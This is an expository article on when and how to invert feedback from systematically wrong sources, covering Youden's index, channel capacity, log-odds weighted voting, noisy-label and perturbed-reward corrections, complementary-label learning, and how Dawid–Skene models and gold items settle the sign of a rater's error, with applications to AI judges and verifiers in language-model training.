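# Inverting feedback that is systematically wrong

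## What it means to invert wrong feedback

Inverting feedback means replacing each of a source's verdicts with its opposite before using it. The source may be a person who rates answers, an AI judge, a forecaster, or an automatic checker such as a software test suite. If a source is wrong far more often than chance, its answers still depend on the truth, and someone who knows this can infer the truth from the errors. Researchers who pay crowds to label data have met people who are wrong this often, and so have investors who bet against bad forecasters. Philosophers call them anti-experts, meaning people whose confidence in a claim is evidence against it. The question has recently become practical for developers of language models, who train their systems on large amounts of imperfect feedback.

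If a rater answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 right, swapping every yes and no makes the 80 wrong answers right and the 20 right answers wrong. The reversed answers are 80% accurate, so they are more useful than those of an ordinary rater who gets 60 right. Reversing the answers of a rater who gets 50 right doesn't improve accuracy, because it corrects as many answers as it spoils.

This calculation required someone who already knew the answers to all 100 questions, and it doesn't establish how the rater will do on question 101.

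### Two error rates and one index

Counting right answers is a safe guide only when good and bad items are about equally common. The general treatment keeps two rates apart. Suppose a source approves or rejects answers, each of which is in fact good or bad. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the source approves, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it approves. Youden's index is the difference:

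J = TPR − FPR

W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 as a summary of diagnostic tests, though C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884. In machine learning it is also called informedness, which Powers (2020) defines in *Evaluation* as the probability that a prediction is informed and not a guess. A perfect source has a J of 1. A source that approves good and bad answers at the same rate has a J of 0 and is useless. A source with a J below 0 is anti-correlated, meaning it approves bad answers at a higher rate than good ones, and at −1 it is perfectly inverted.

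An inverted source approves exactly what the original rejected. Its true-positive rate is therefore 1 − TPR and its false-positive rate 1 − FPR, and the difference between them is

(1 − TPR) − (1 − FPR) = FPR − TPR = −J

Inversion changes the sign of J but not its size. A source at −0.6 moves to 0.6, and a source at 0 stays there. Inversion does harm when J is positive, since a source at 0.3 moves to −0.3. Powers shows this on a plot of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, where chance performance lies on the diagonal. A system below the diagonal, which Powers calls "perverse", is a good system with its labels reversed.

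The sign of J determines whether a judge ranks the better of two AI models higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a share x of a model's answers is good, the judge approves a share FPR + J·x of all its answers. A true gap of 10 percentage points between two models therefore appears as a gap of 10·J points. With a J of 0.5 the better model leads by 5 points, and with a J of −0.5 it trails by 5. In the second case, reversing the verdicts puts the models in the right order, but the gap is still half its true size.

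### Why low accuracy is not the test

Accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on the items. Write p for the share of good answers in the set. Then, as Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, set out,

accuracy = p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − FPR)

When p is one half, accuracy reduces to (1 + J)/2, which is below one half exactly when J is negative. If "yes" was the right answer to half of the 100 questions, the rater with 20 right has a J of −0.6. When good answers are rare or common, accuracy can fall below one half even though J is positive, or stay above one half even though J is negative. The table shows three judges who each see the same 10 good and 90 bad answers.

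| What the judge does | Accuracy | J | Accuracy after inversion | J after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all 10 good answers and 80 of the bad | 80% | −0.11 | 20% | 0.11 |
| Approves all 10 good answers and 60 of the bad | 40% | 0.33 | 60% | −0.33 |
| Rejects everything | 90% | 0 | 10% | 0 |

The judge with 80% accuracy has approved ten answers, and all of them are bad. It reaches 80% only because most answers are bad and it rejects most of them. The judge with 40% accuracy is wrong more often than it is right, so reversing its verdicts would raise its accuracy to 60%, but it would then reject every good answer in the set. Both judges are less accurate than the one that rejects every answer without looking.

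Inverting the 80% judge's verdicts would gain little. An answer it rejected has an 11% chance of being good, against 10% for the whole set, so its verdicts barely change what one should believe about most answers. The evidence that it is anti-correlated is also weak, because a judge that approved ten of the hundred answers at random would miss all ten good ones about a third of the time.

Accuracy and J can also rank two judges differently when both are better than chance. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.61. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%, for a J of 0.49, yet it was more accurate, at 90% against 85%. Collot and colleagues recommend replacing accuracy with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and on bad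 items, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### Careless, biased and reversed sources

A source can make many errors without being anti-correlated, and carelessness is the mildest case. Suppose a competent rater stops paying attention on some share m of the items and tosses a coin for those. J shrinks to (1 − m) times its former value. It reaches 0 when the rater tosses a coin for every item, and it never goes below 0. Raykar and Yu use the word "spammer" for an annotator whose J is 0, meaning that the labels have no relation to the truth. Such an annotator may have misunderstood the instructions, not looked at the items, or be a bot. A careless rater whose J is above 0 still provides useful information, and reversing the labels would make them misleading.

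A rater can be biased toward one verdict without being systematically wrong. A rater who approves 90% of everything, good or bad, has a J of 0, and inversion only produces a rater who approves 10% of everything. In practice, strongly biased raters can often still tell good responses from bad ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that mark responses right or wrong during training. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model acting as verifier approved 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A different model, AceMath-7B-RM, had the opposite bias on other test sets, approving 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of the correct ones. Those rates give J values of about 0.50 and 0.59, so although both verifiers make many mistakes, inverting either would make its feedback much worse.

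Feedback that contains errors is truly anti-correlated with quality only if its source responds to the difference between good and bad, or to something that correlates with it, and gets the direction wrong. Examples are a rater who reads a scale upside down and a judge who rewards long answers on a task where the long answers are mostly wrong. Both are adversarial annotators in the statistical sense, though the cause may be an honest misunderstanding. Raykar and Yu call such annotators malicious and point out that they are good annotators once someone detects them and flips their labels.

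For that reason, their score for ranking annotators is J squared, which ranks an annotator with a J of −0.8 equally with one at 0.8. In a simulation with ten good annotators, ten spammers and ten malicious ones, the score ranked all ten spammers at the bottom, with the good and malicious annotators mixed together above them. Because squaring discards the sign, the score shows whether an annotator's labels carry a signal but not whether to invert them.

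### Three conditions for inversion

Inversion can be expected to help only if the source is anti-correlated with the correct answers, someone can establish the direction of the correlation, and that direction stays the same on new cases. A source can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

For the reasons above, a source is anti-correlated with the truth only when its J is negative. A high error rate is not enough to show this, and neither is accuracy below one half unless the items are balanced. A further calculation is needed to determine how much can be learned from a source with a given negative J, and when a correction formula does better than plain reversal.

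Telling whether a source is usually right or usually wrong requires something besides its own answers. A rater who gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a rater who gets 80 right could give opposite answers to every question, and without an answer key, nothing in their answers would show which rater is usually wrong. The key may be a set of gold items, which are questions whose right answers are already known, or it may come from other annotators. Raykar and Yu describe algorithms that start from the majority vote and estimate every annotator's error rates from there, which in effect assumes that the majority is usually right.

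The requirement that the direction hold on new cases is easy to overlook because a single J averages over the items tested. For example, a rater might get 50 science questions right and 50 history questions wrong. With equal numbers of yes and no answers in each subject, J is 1 for science, −1 for history, and 0 overall. Reversing every answer would leave the total score unchanged, but reversing only the history answers would make it perfect. An auditor who tested the rater only on history would measure a J of −1, reverse every answer, and make all the science answers wrong.

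A verifier's error rates can change even when it judges only one kind of item. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It therefore approved 83% of the stronger model's wrong answers, so its J for that model is positive only if it approved more than 83% of the correct ones. A verifier's J can thus fall toward zero, and possibly below it, even if the verifier doesn't change.

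### How feedback trains a language model

The two main ways to train a language model on verdicts are preference pairs and reinforcement learning, and developers often use one after the other. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two training pipelines, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, that start with example answers, then use preference pairs, and end with reinforcement learning from a verifier. An AI judge chose the winner and loser in about 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs.

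A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. In the classic method, the developer first trains a reward model on many such pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is usually a language model converted to output a single number. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a shortcut, direct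 preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

Swapping every label in the data reverses the signs of the best-fitting scores, because the formula gives the second response a probability equal to one minus that of the first. Every pair also has one better and one worse response, and Collot and colleagues note that such comparisons produce balanced labels, for which accuracy is a suitable measure. A rater who picks the better response in 20% of pairs is therefore anti-correlated with the correct labels on those pairs. The scores are less reliable beyond them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a reward model is a proxy that the data leave underdetermined outside the cases they cover.

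In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the language model writes several responses to one prompt, and the verifier scores each one separately, instead of in pairs, giving 1 for right or 0 for wrong. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If the verifier approves two responses out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each approved response gets about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every result is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

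Inverting the verifier replaces each score with one minus that score. The group average changes in the same way and the standard deviation stays the same, so every result keeps its size but changes sign, and the two approved responses now get −1.73. Good responses earn an average score of TPR and bad ones an average of FPR. Since the program subtracts the same group average from both, the gap between them is still J before the division. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bases a mathematical model of training on this gap. In it, a positive J makes bad responses steadily rarer, a J of zero leaves the trained model drifting, and a negative J makes bad responses more common until they take over. In that last case, inverting the verifier would drive bad responses out instead, as long as its error rates held.

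## How much a constantly wrong source can teach

The simplest case to analyse is a source with known, constant error rates. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948, gives an exact value for each of its answers. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces the model for this, the binary symmetric channel, with a noisy disk drive that returns a 0 for a 1, or a 1 for a 0, with a fixed probability. The model fits a rater of yes-or-no questions who is wrong equally often when the right answer is yes and when it is no.

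### The information in each answer

One bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let p now stand for the source's accuracy. The uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The lecture notes *Information Theory* (2013) give the information that an output carries about an input as the uncertainty about the output, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the input. When yes and no are equally common, the first quantity is 1 bit and the second is H(p). The difference is the channel's capacity:

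C = 1 − H(p)

| Accuracy of the source | Bits per answer |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.531 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.278 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.119 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.029 |
| 45% or 55% | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0 |

H(p) is the same for p and 1 − p, so a rater with 20% accuracy gives exactly as much information as one with 80%, provided the user knows which of the two it is. A rater that is wrong only slightly more often than right gives almost no information. It takes about 38 answers from a rater with 45% accuracy to match the information in one answer from a rater with 20%.

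Shannon's theorem shows that a sender can approach capacity by encoding messages before transmission, but nobody encodes the truth before a rater sees it, so labelling falls well short of that limit. A user can instead collect several answers to the same question and take a majority vote. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) proves that if M workers err independently and their average accuracy p is above one half, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most exp(−M(2p − 1)²/2). This bound guarantees an error probability below 1% with 26 workers at 80% accuracy or 922 at 55%. An exact calculation gives smaller numbers, 13 and about 540, but a similar ratio. The same numbers apply to workers with 20% and 45% accuracy if the user reverses their votes.

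The square comes from the way random errors average out. If a yes label counts as +1 and a no label as −1, the right answer leads by 2p − 1 per label on average, while the random variation in the average of M labels shrinks only as 1/√M. The lead stands out from the variation when M is large compared with 1/(2p − 1)², or equivalently 1/(1 − 2p)². Halving a source's distance from one half therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. When the two error rates are equal, 2p − 1 is Youden's index, J, so the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/J², whatever the sign of J.

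These numbers depend on the errors being independent. Asking one rater the same question 26 times would not help much, since the rater would probably repeat the mistake.

### Votes with negative weight

Panels usually mix sources of different quality, and a simple majority counts them all alike. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate their result. Suppose that each voter's accuracy p is known, that the voters err independently, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The rule with the fewest errors then counts each yes as +1 and each no as −1, multiplies each vote by the weight

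w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and follows the sign of the total.

The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. A voter with accuracy p says yes with probability p if the right answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. A yes from that voter therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by p/(1 − p). The factors of independent voters multiply, so their logarithms, which are the weights, add. At 80% accuracy the factor is 4 and the weight is 1.39. At 50% the factor is 1 and the weight is 0. At 20% the factor is one quarter and the weight is −1.39, so the vote counts for the opposite side without anyone having to decide to invert it.

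In an example with three voters, Anna and Ben are each right 70% of the time, and Carl is right 20% of the time. A majority vote is right 57.4% of the time, which is worse than Anna alone. Ignoring Carl and tossing a coin when Anna and Ben disagree gives 70%. Reversing Carl's vote and using it alone gives 80%. Weighting each vote by the voter's log-odds of being right (0.85, 0.85 and −1.39) gives 82.6%.

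With these weights, unanimous agreement is weak evidence. If all three say yes, the odds of yes are only 1.36 to 1, or 58%. If Anna and Ben say yes and Carl says no, the odds are almost 22 to 1, or 96%. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) justifies the weights with a proof that compares such patterns with their opposites. When Anna and Ben agree and Carl dissents, either they are right and he is wrong (probability 0.392) or the reverse is true (probability 0.018). No rule can be right in both cases, so the best rule picks the more likely one.

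Berend and Kontorovich also show how fast errors fall as a panel grows. A voter with accuracy p and weight w contributes (p − ½) · w to a total Φ, and the weighted vote errs with a probability of at most exp(−Φ/2). For a voter below one half, both factors are negative, so the contribution is positive, and someone with 20% accuracy adds as much as someone with 80%. Independence is the only assumption that Berend and Kontorovich consider truly restrictive. If yes is more common than no, the user can estimate the odds of yes and add their logarithm to the weighted vote. Voters who are usually wrong and share a misconception are harder to handle, because the formula counts the same mistake several times.

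Some voting schemes rule out inversion. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes weighted majority voting with weights that cannot be negative. The best such a scheme can do with Carl is ignore him, which leaves it at 70%.

The logarithm also causes trouble when the accuracies are estimates. A worker who missed all five test questions would have an estimated accuracy of 0 and a weight of minus infinity, so a single vote from that worker would overrule everyone else. Li and Yu therefore prefer a weight proportional to 2p − 1 when there are two options. This weight also changes sign at one half and nearly matches the logarithm around that point, but it stays bounded at the extremes.

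Berend and Kontorovich point out that these weights closely resemble those in AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997. AdaBoost trains a series of weak classifiers, each with extra emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. A classifier with a weighted error rate of ε gets the weight ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is half the log-odds weight. At an error rate of 80%, the weight is −0.69, so the classifier's votes count in reverse. AdaBoost can do this because it measures each classifier against labelled examples. This method is unreliable when the labels are wrong, and researchers have found AdaBoost very sensitive to such noise.

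### Correcting the loss or the reward

Voting requires several judgments of the same item, and training data often have only one. A model can still learn from faulty labels if the errors average out over many items. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction departs from the label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the usual loss with one whose average over the source's errors equals the loss on the true labels. Write L(good) for the loss if the item's label were "good" and L(bad) for the loss if it were "bad". The corrected loss is then

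after an approval: [(1 − FPR) · L(good) − (1 − TPR) · L(bad)] / J

after a rejection: [TPR · L(bad) − FPR · L(good)] / J

Natarajan and colleagues write the denominator as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which are the share of good items the source rejects and the share of bad items it approves. Gupta and Joshi equate this quantity with Youden's index.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning, where the faulty signal is a reward. If the true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, their formula simplifies to

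corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

| Source | TPR | FPR | J | Corrected reward for an approval | Corrected reward for a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Mostly wrong | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| Nearly random | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 25.50 | −24.50 |

In every row, good responses earn 1 on average and bad ones 0. With the mostly wrong source, a good response gets −0.33 a fifth of the time and 1.33 otherwise, which averages to 1.

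A negative denominator gives a rejection a higher corrected value than an approval, so the formula inverts the source's feedback automatically. Natarajan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the two error rates add up to less than 1, but the corrected values are still right on average for any J other than 0. A user can also satisfy the assumption by swapping the labels first, which gives the same corrected values. For example, swapping turns error rates of 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.2 and 0.2.

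A denominator near zero causes more trouble. For the nearly random source, the corrected rewards are about 25 or −25 when the true rewards differ by only 1, so the learner has to average over very many of them. Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of the corrected reward is at most 4/J² when the largest true reward is 1. That limit is about 11 for a J of 0.6 and 10,000 for a J of 0.02. The number of samples that guarantees a good policy grows by a factor of at most order 1/J², the same rate as for votes. When J is exactly 0, the formula divides by zero.

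Small mistakes about the error rates also matter most when the source is nearly random. If that source's FPR were estimated at 0.52 instead of 0.49, J would be −0.01 and every corrected reward would have the wrong sign. The same mistake about the mostly wrong source would change J from −0.60 to −0.63, which hardly matters.

Wang and colleagues suggest blending the corrected reward with the uncorrected one to reduce the variance. This is riskier when the source is anti-correlated. The average gap between good and bad responses is 1 under the corrected reward and J under the raw one. If J is −0.6, the blend favours bad responses once the raw reward makes up more than 62.5% of it.

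In GRPO, the correction inverts the feedback if J is negative and has no effect if J is positive. Subtracting the FPR shifts all scores in a group equally, and dividing by J rescales them equally. GRPO already centres and rescales each group's scores, which cancels both steps except for the sign of J. The full correction is more useful when the size of a reward matters, for example when a developer adds a verifier's verdict to another score.

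### When the two error rates differ

Reversing the labels is enough when the source errs equally often on good and bad items. When the error rates differ, reversal fixes the direction but leaves a bias. Suppose a source approves 10% of good items and 60% of bad ones. After reversal it approves 90% of good items and 40% of bad ones, a difference (J) of 0.5. An item with probability g of being good is then labeled "good" with probability 0.4 + 0.5g, which is more than one half when g is above 0.2. A model that learns to predict the likelier label will therefore accept items that have only a 21% chance of being good.

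Natarajan and colleagues derive this shift in the decision threshold and a simple remedy for it. In this example, an item with an even chance of being good has a 0.65 probability of being labelled "good", so the model should use 0.65 as its threshold. Training can achieve this by weighting mistakes on items labelled "bad" by 0.65 and mistakes on items labelled "good" by 0.35. On one synthetic data set, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

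Votes need a similar adjustment, because a single weight cannot describe a source whose approvals and rejections differ in strength. When error rates are known, the optimal rule given by Ibrahim and colleagues uses the logarithm of each separate probability. If each item is either good or bad, an approval adds ln(TPR/FPR) to the evidence that the item is good, and a rejection adds ln((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)). For the source that approves 10% of good items and 60% of bad ones, these values are −1.79 and 0.81, so its approval is stronger evidence against an item than its rejection is in favour.

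In the extreme case, a source never approves a good item, so each approval proves that the item is bad. If it also approves half of the bad items, its J is −0.5, and each verdict carries 0.31 bits on average when good and bad items are equally common. A source with the same J that is wrong equally often about good and bad items, approving 25% of the good and 75% of the bad, carries only 0.19 bits per verdict.

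### More than two possible answers

Knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one if there are two options, but leaves three candidates if there are four. Identifying one of four equally likely answers takes 2 bits, and choosing among the remaining three still takes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. A source that is always wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options therefore supplies 0.415 bits. For K options, it supplies log₂(K/(K − 1)) bits.

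| Options | Bits needed to identify the answer | Bits from one always-wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.014 |

With four options, a source that is always wrong is about as informative as one that is right 61% of the time. A user who can consult many independent sources of this kind needs 5.5 answers on average to eliminate all three wrong options. If an AI judge always picks the worse of two responses, the user can find the better one by reversing the verdict, but a model that always writes a wrong answer to an open question reveals very little about the right one.

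The accuracy below which a vote should count against an option also depends on the number of options. For a worker who chooses among K options, is right with probability p and spreads errors evenly over the wrong options, Li and Yu give the optimal weight as ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p equals 1/K. With four options, a worker who is right 30% of the time is usually wrong but still has a positive weight of 0.25. The weight turns negative only below 25%. At 10% it is −1.10, so the vote lowers the score of the option the worker chose but does not distinguish among the other three.

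Machine-learning researchers have used this kind of negative information to train classifiers. A complementary label names a class that an item does not belong to. In 2017 Ishida and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn from such labels alone. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) explains that their proof holds only for certain loss functions and only if every wrong class is equally likely to be the label.

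The method works because the right class is conspicuous by its absence. Suppose a source labels many near-identical pictures and always gives a wrong label, choosing evenly among the wrong ones. If a picture is a dog with probability q, the source calls it a dog with probability (1 − q)/(K − 1). Solving for q gives

q = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of "dog" labels)

Suppose there are four classes, and 5% of the labels are "dog", 30% "cat", 32% "bird" and 33% "fish". The formula gives these classes probabilities of 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%, respectively. In practice the pictures all differ, and the classifier pools the evidence across similar ones.

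A later version, in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018), works with any loss function. It adds up the losses for all K classes and subtracts K − 1 times the loss for the class that the label rules out. When the result is averaged over the possible wrong labels, only the loss for the right class remains. With two classes, the formula reduces to the loss for the opposite label, which is plain inversion. With more classes, the subtracted term can make the total negative, so the paper also includes a version that prevents this but introduces some bias.

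A source that is always wrong supplies the least information when its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Suppose there are four options, and the source picks one particular wrong option 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, with a different most common error for each right answer. It then supplies 1.08 bits. If it always replaces each right answer with the same wrong one, calling every cat a dog, every dog a bird, every bird a fish and every fish a cat, it supplies the full 2 bits, and a user with the list of substitutions can recover every correct label.

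This requires each right answer to have its own substitute. A source that calls cats dogs and calls everything else a cat supplies only 0.81 bits, because its answers show which animals are cats but not which of the others are dogs, birds or fish. Wang and colleagues state this requirement using the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true value and one column for each reported value. Their correction multiplies the rewards by the inverse of this matrix, which exists only if no row is a linear combination of the others. In this example, the rows for dogs, birds and fish are identical, so the matrix has no inverse.

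*Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* describes a method for complementary labels that are neither even nor fixed. It estimates the probability of each substitution and trains with the resulting matrix. The same approach extends to ratings. A rater who reads a five-point scale upside down swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 and leaves 3 unchanged, so every rating is recoverable. For continuous scores, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each as a separate value. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) generalizes this model so that the perturbed scores can remain continuous. Finer intervals reduce the rounding error but make the matrix larger. The 17 intervals that Wang and colleagues used for a pendulum-balancing task already imply 272 separate error rates.

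## How anyone can tell which way the feedback points

Weighted votes and corrected rewards require a source's error rates, which in practice someone has to estimate. The answers of several raters can reveal the size of each rater's J, but not its sign.

The standard method for learning from answers alone is the Dawid–Skene model, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label, every rater has fixed true-positive and false-positive rates, and raters err independently of one another. Fitting usually starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. The program computes each rater's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

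### Why the answers fit two explanations

Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay each approve or reject every item in a large set. Here are two explanations of their verdicts:

| | If most items are good | If most items are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good items | 60% | 40% |
| Dora approves | 90% of good, 30% of bad | 30% of good, 90% of bad |
| Emil approves | 70% of good, 20% of bad | 20% of good, 70% of bad |
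| Fay approves | 30% of good, 70% of bad | 70% of good, 30% of bad |

If most items are good, all three raters approve an item with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7, which is 0.130. If most items are bad, the same two products appear in the opposite order, and the total is again 0.130. This holds for all eight possible patterns of verdicts, so collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Zhang and Martinez (2025) state the general rule in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Exchanging the labels "good" and "bad", along with every rater's two approval rates, leaves the likelihood (the probability of the observed answers under the model) unchanged. The exchange also reverses the sign of every J.

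The size of each J survives the exchange, and three raters are enough to find it. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariance between two raters, which measures how far they agree beyond what their overall approval rates would produce. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as −1, and s is the share of good items, then

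covariance = 4s(1 − s) · J₁ · J₂

In the example, the covariance is 0.288 for Dora and Emil, −0.230 for Dora and Fay, and −0.192 for Emil and Fay. Multiplying Dora's two covariances and dividing by the third gives 0.346, which is 4s(1 − s) times the square of her J. Since s is either 60% or 40%, her J must be 0.6 or −0.6. The negative covariances also show that Fay is on the opposite side from the other two. Only which side is right remains unknown, and one yes-or-no fact would settle it.

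That fact could be which label is more common among the items. The two explanations differ on whether most items are good, so knowing this rules one out. Jaffe and colleagues mention epidemiology, where the overall rate of a disease is often available. If one explanation implies that 5% of a population is ill and the other implies 95%, the choice is easy. This doesn't work when the labels are equally common, because both explanations then give a share of 50%. Preference pairs have this problem when the two responses appear in random order, since the first response is better half the time under either explanation.

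Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly doesn't help either. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per item from seven open-weight models. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the verdicts were so similar that ten were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even fully independent verdicts would be consistent with both explanations. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for AI judges that rate on several levels, showing that averaging more judges cannot remove some limits on what can be learned from their ratings.

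### Assumptions that break the tie

The usual way to choose is to assume that most raters do better than chance. Jaffe and colleagues require that more than half of them have a J above zero. Under this assumption, Dora and Emil outvote Fay, so we choose the explanation in which most items are good.

Software often makes this assumption through its starting guess instead of stating it as a formula. The fitting procedure moves from that guess to a nearby best fit, so the guess determines which of the two equally good fits it reaches. Starting from the majority vote favours the fit that agrees with the majority. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) instead starts from a table in which every annotator is almost always right, and notes that this also avoids the label swap.

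With a single AI judge there is no majority to rely on, so Zhang and Martinez require only that J be positive. Even the smallest model they tested met this requirement. It approved 79% of wrong responses but about 88% of correct ones, so its J was 0.09. A majority vote over the judge's repeated verdicts would require more, because it works only if the judge is usually right about good items and usually right about bad ones.

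The requirement failed in 7 of Zhang and Martinez's 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, all on the harder test set with a prompt that withheld the reference answer. They scored each fit by the chance that it ranked a random correct response above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The seven combinations averaged 0.37 and were the only ones below 0.5. The method ranked their responses backwards because it assumed that the judge tended to favor correct responses.

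An assumption about the majority also fails when raters copy each other or share a misconception. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes software that combines labels from many hand-written rules, and gives an extreme example. Five rules always vote identically and are right half the time, while five others err independently and are right 99% of the time. If a model treats all ten rules as independent, it estimates that the five identical rules are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate, because it takes perfect agreement as evidence of accuracy.

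If the copies are right only 20% of the time, the model still fits best when it treats them as perfect, which puts the independent rules at about 21% accuracy. Someone who trusted these estimates would reverse the five good rules and keep the five bad ones. To avoid such errors, Ratner and colleagues' software searches for rules that vote together and models their dependence.

Knowing one honest annotator can replace the assumption that most annotators are honest. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) splits the crowd into two groups based on how often each pair of annotators agrees. Telling which group is honest requires outside information. If most annotators are assumed to be honest, the larger group is the honest one, and the method can tolerate adversaries in up to half the crowd. If one annotator is known to be honest, that person's group is the honest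 one, even if it is smaller. In simulations with 60 annotators, the method was more accurate than competing methods for most shares of adversaries when it was given one honest annotator. Using a trusted annotator this way depends on the split being right and on that person not sharing the misconception the user hopes to detect.

Gold items provide the most direct evidence. Zhang and Martinez prove that once some items have true labels, the assumption that J is positive is no longer needed, so the model can represent a judge that is systematically wrong. Gold labels still require trust, because they usually come from people. Zhang and Martinez found that the published human labels for some of their items were hard to settle.

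### How many gold items it takes

Suppose a user tests a source on 20 gold items, half good and half bad, and reverses its feedback if it gets fewer than 10 right. If it gets exactly 10 right, the user tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse it. Assume that the source errs independently on each item, and equally often on good and bad items.

A source whose true accuracy is 0.30 has a 1.7% chance of getting 11 or more right and a 3.1% chance of getting exactly 10 right. The user therefore picks the wrong direction 3.3% of the time. At a true accuracy of 0.45, these chances rise to 24.9% and 15.9%, and the user picks the wrong direction 32.9% of the time.

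| True accuracy | Chance of the wrong direction with 20 gold items | Gold items needed to bring that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2% | 13 |
| 0.30 | 3.3% | 31 |
| 0.40 | 18.6% | about 130 |
| 0.45 | 32.9% | about 540 |

The number of gold items needed grows roughly as 1/J², as does the number of votes needed in a majority vote. Twenty gold items are therefore enough to find a badly inverted source, but they give little evidence about one that is slightly worse than chance. A user who follows this rule will also wrongly reverse one in three sources that are right 55% of the time.

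The mix of gold items also matters. If only 5 of 100 are good, the estimate of the true-positive rate rests on five verdicts, and the other 95 cannot make up for that. Someone who only wants to know the sign of J should choose roughly equal numbers of good and bad items.

These calculations ignore what the user believed beforehand. Suppose that 99 raters in 100 are right 70% of the time, and the remaining one is right 30% of the time. A score of 6 right out of 20 is 879 times more likely from a rater with 30% accuracy than from one with 70%. After allowing for how rare the less accurate raters are, the odds are about 9 to 1 that a rater with this score is usually wrong. A score of 8 out of 20 is only 30 times more likely from a less accurate rater, so there is a 77% chance that it came from a good rater who had bad luck. Reversing that rater's answers would probably be a mistake, even though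 most of them were wrong.

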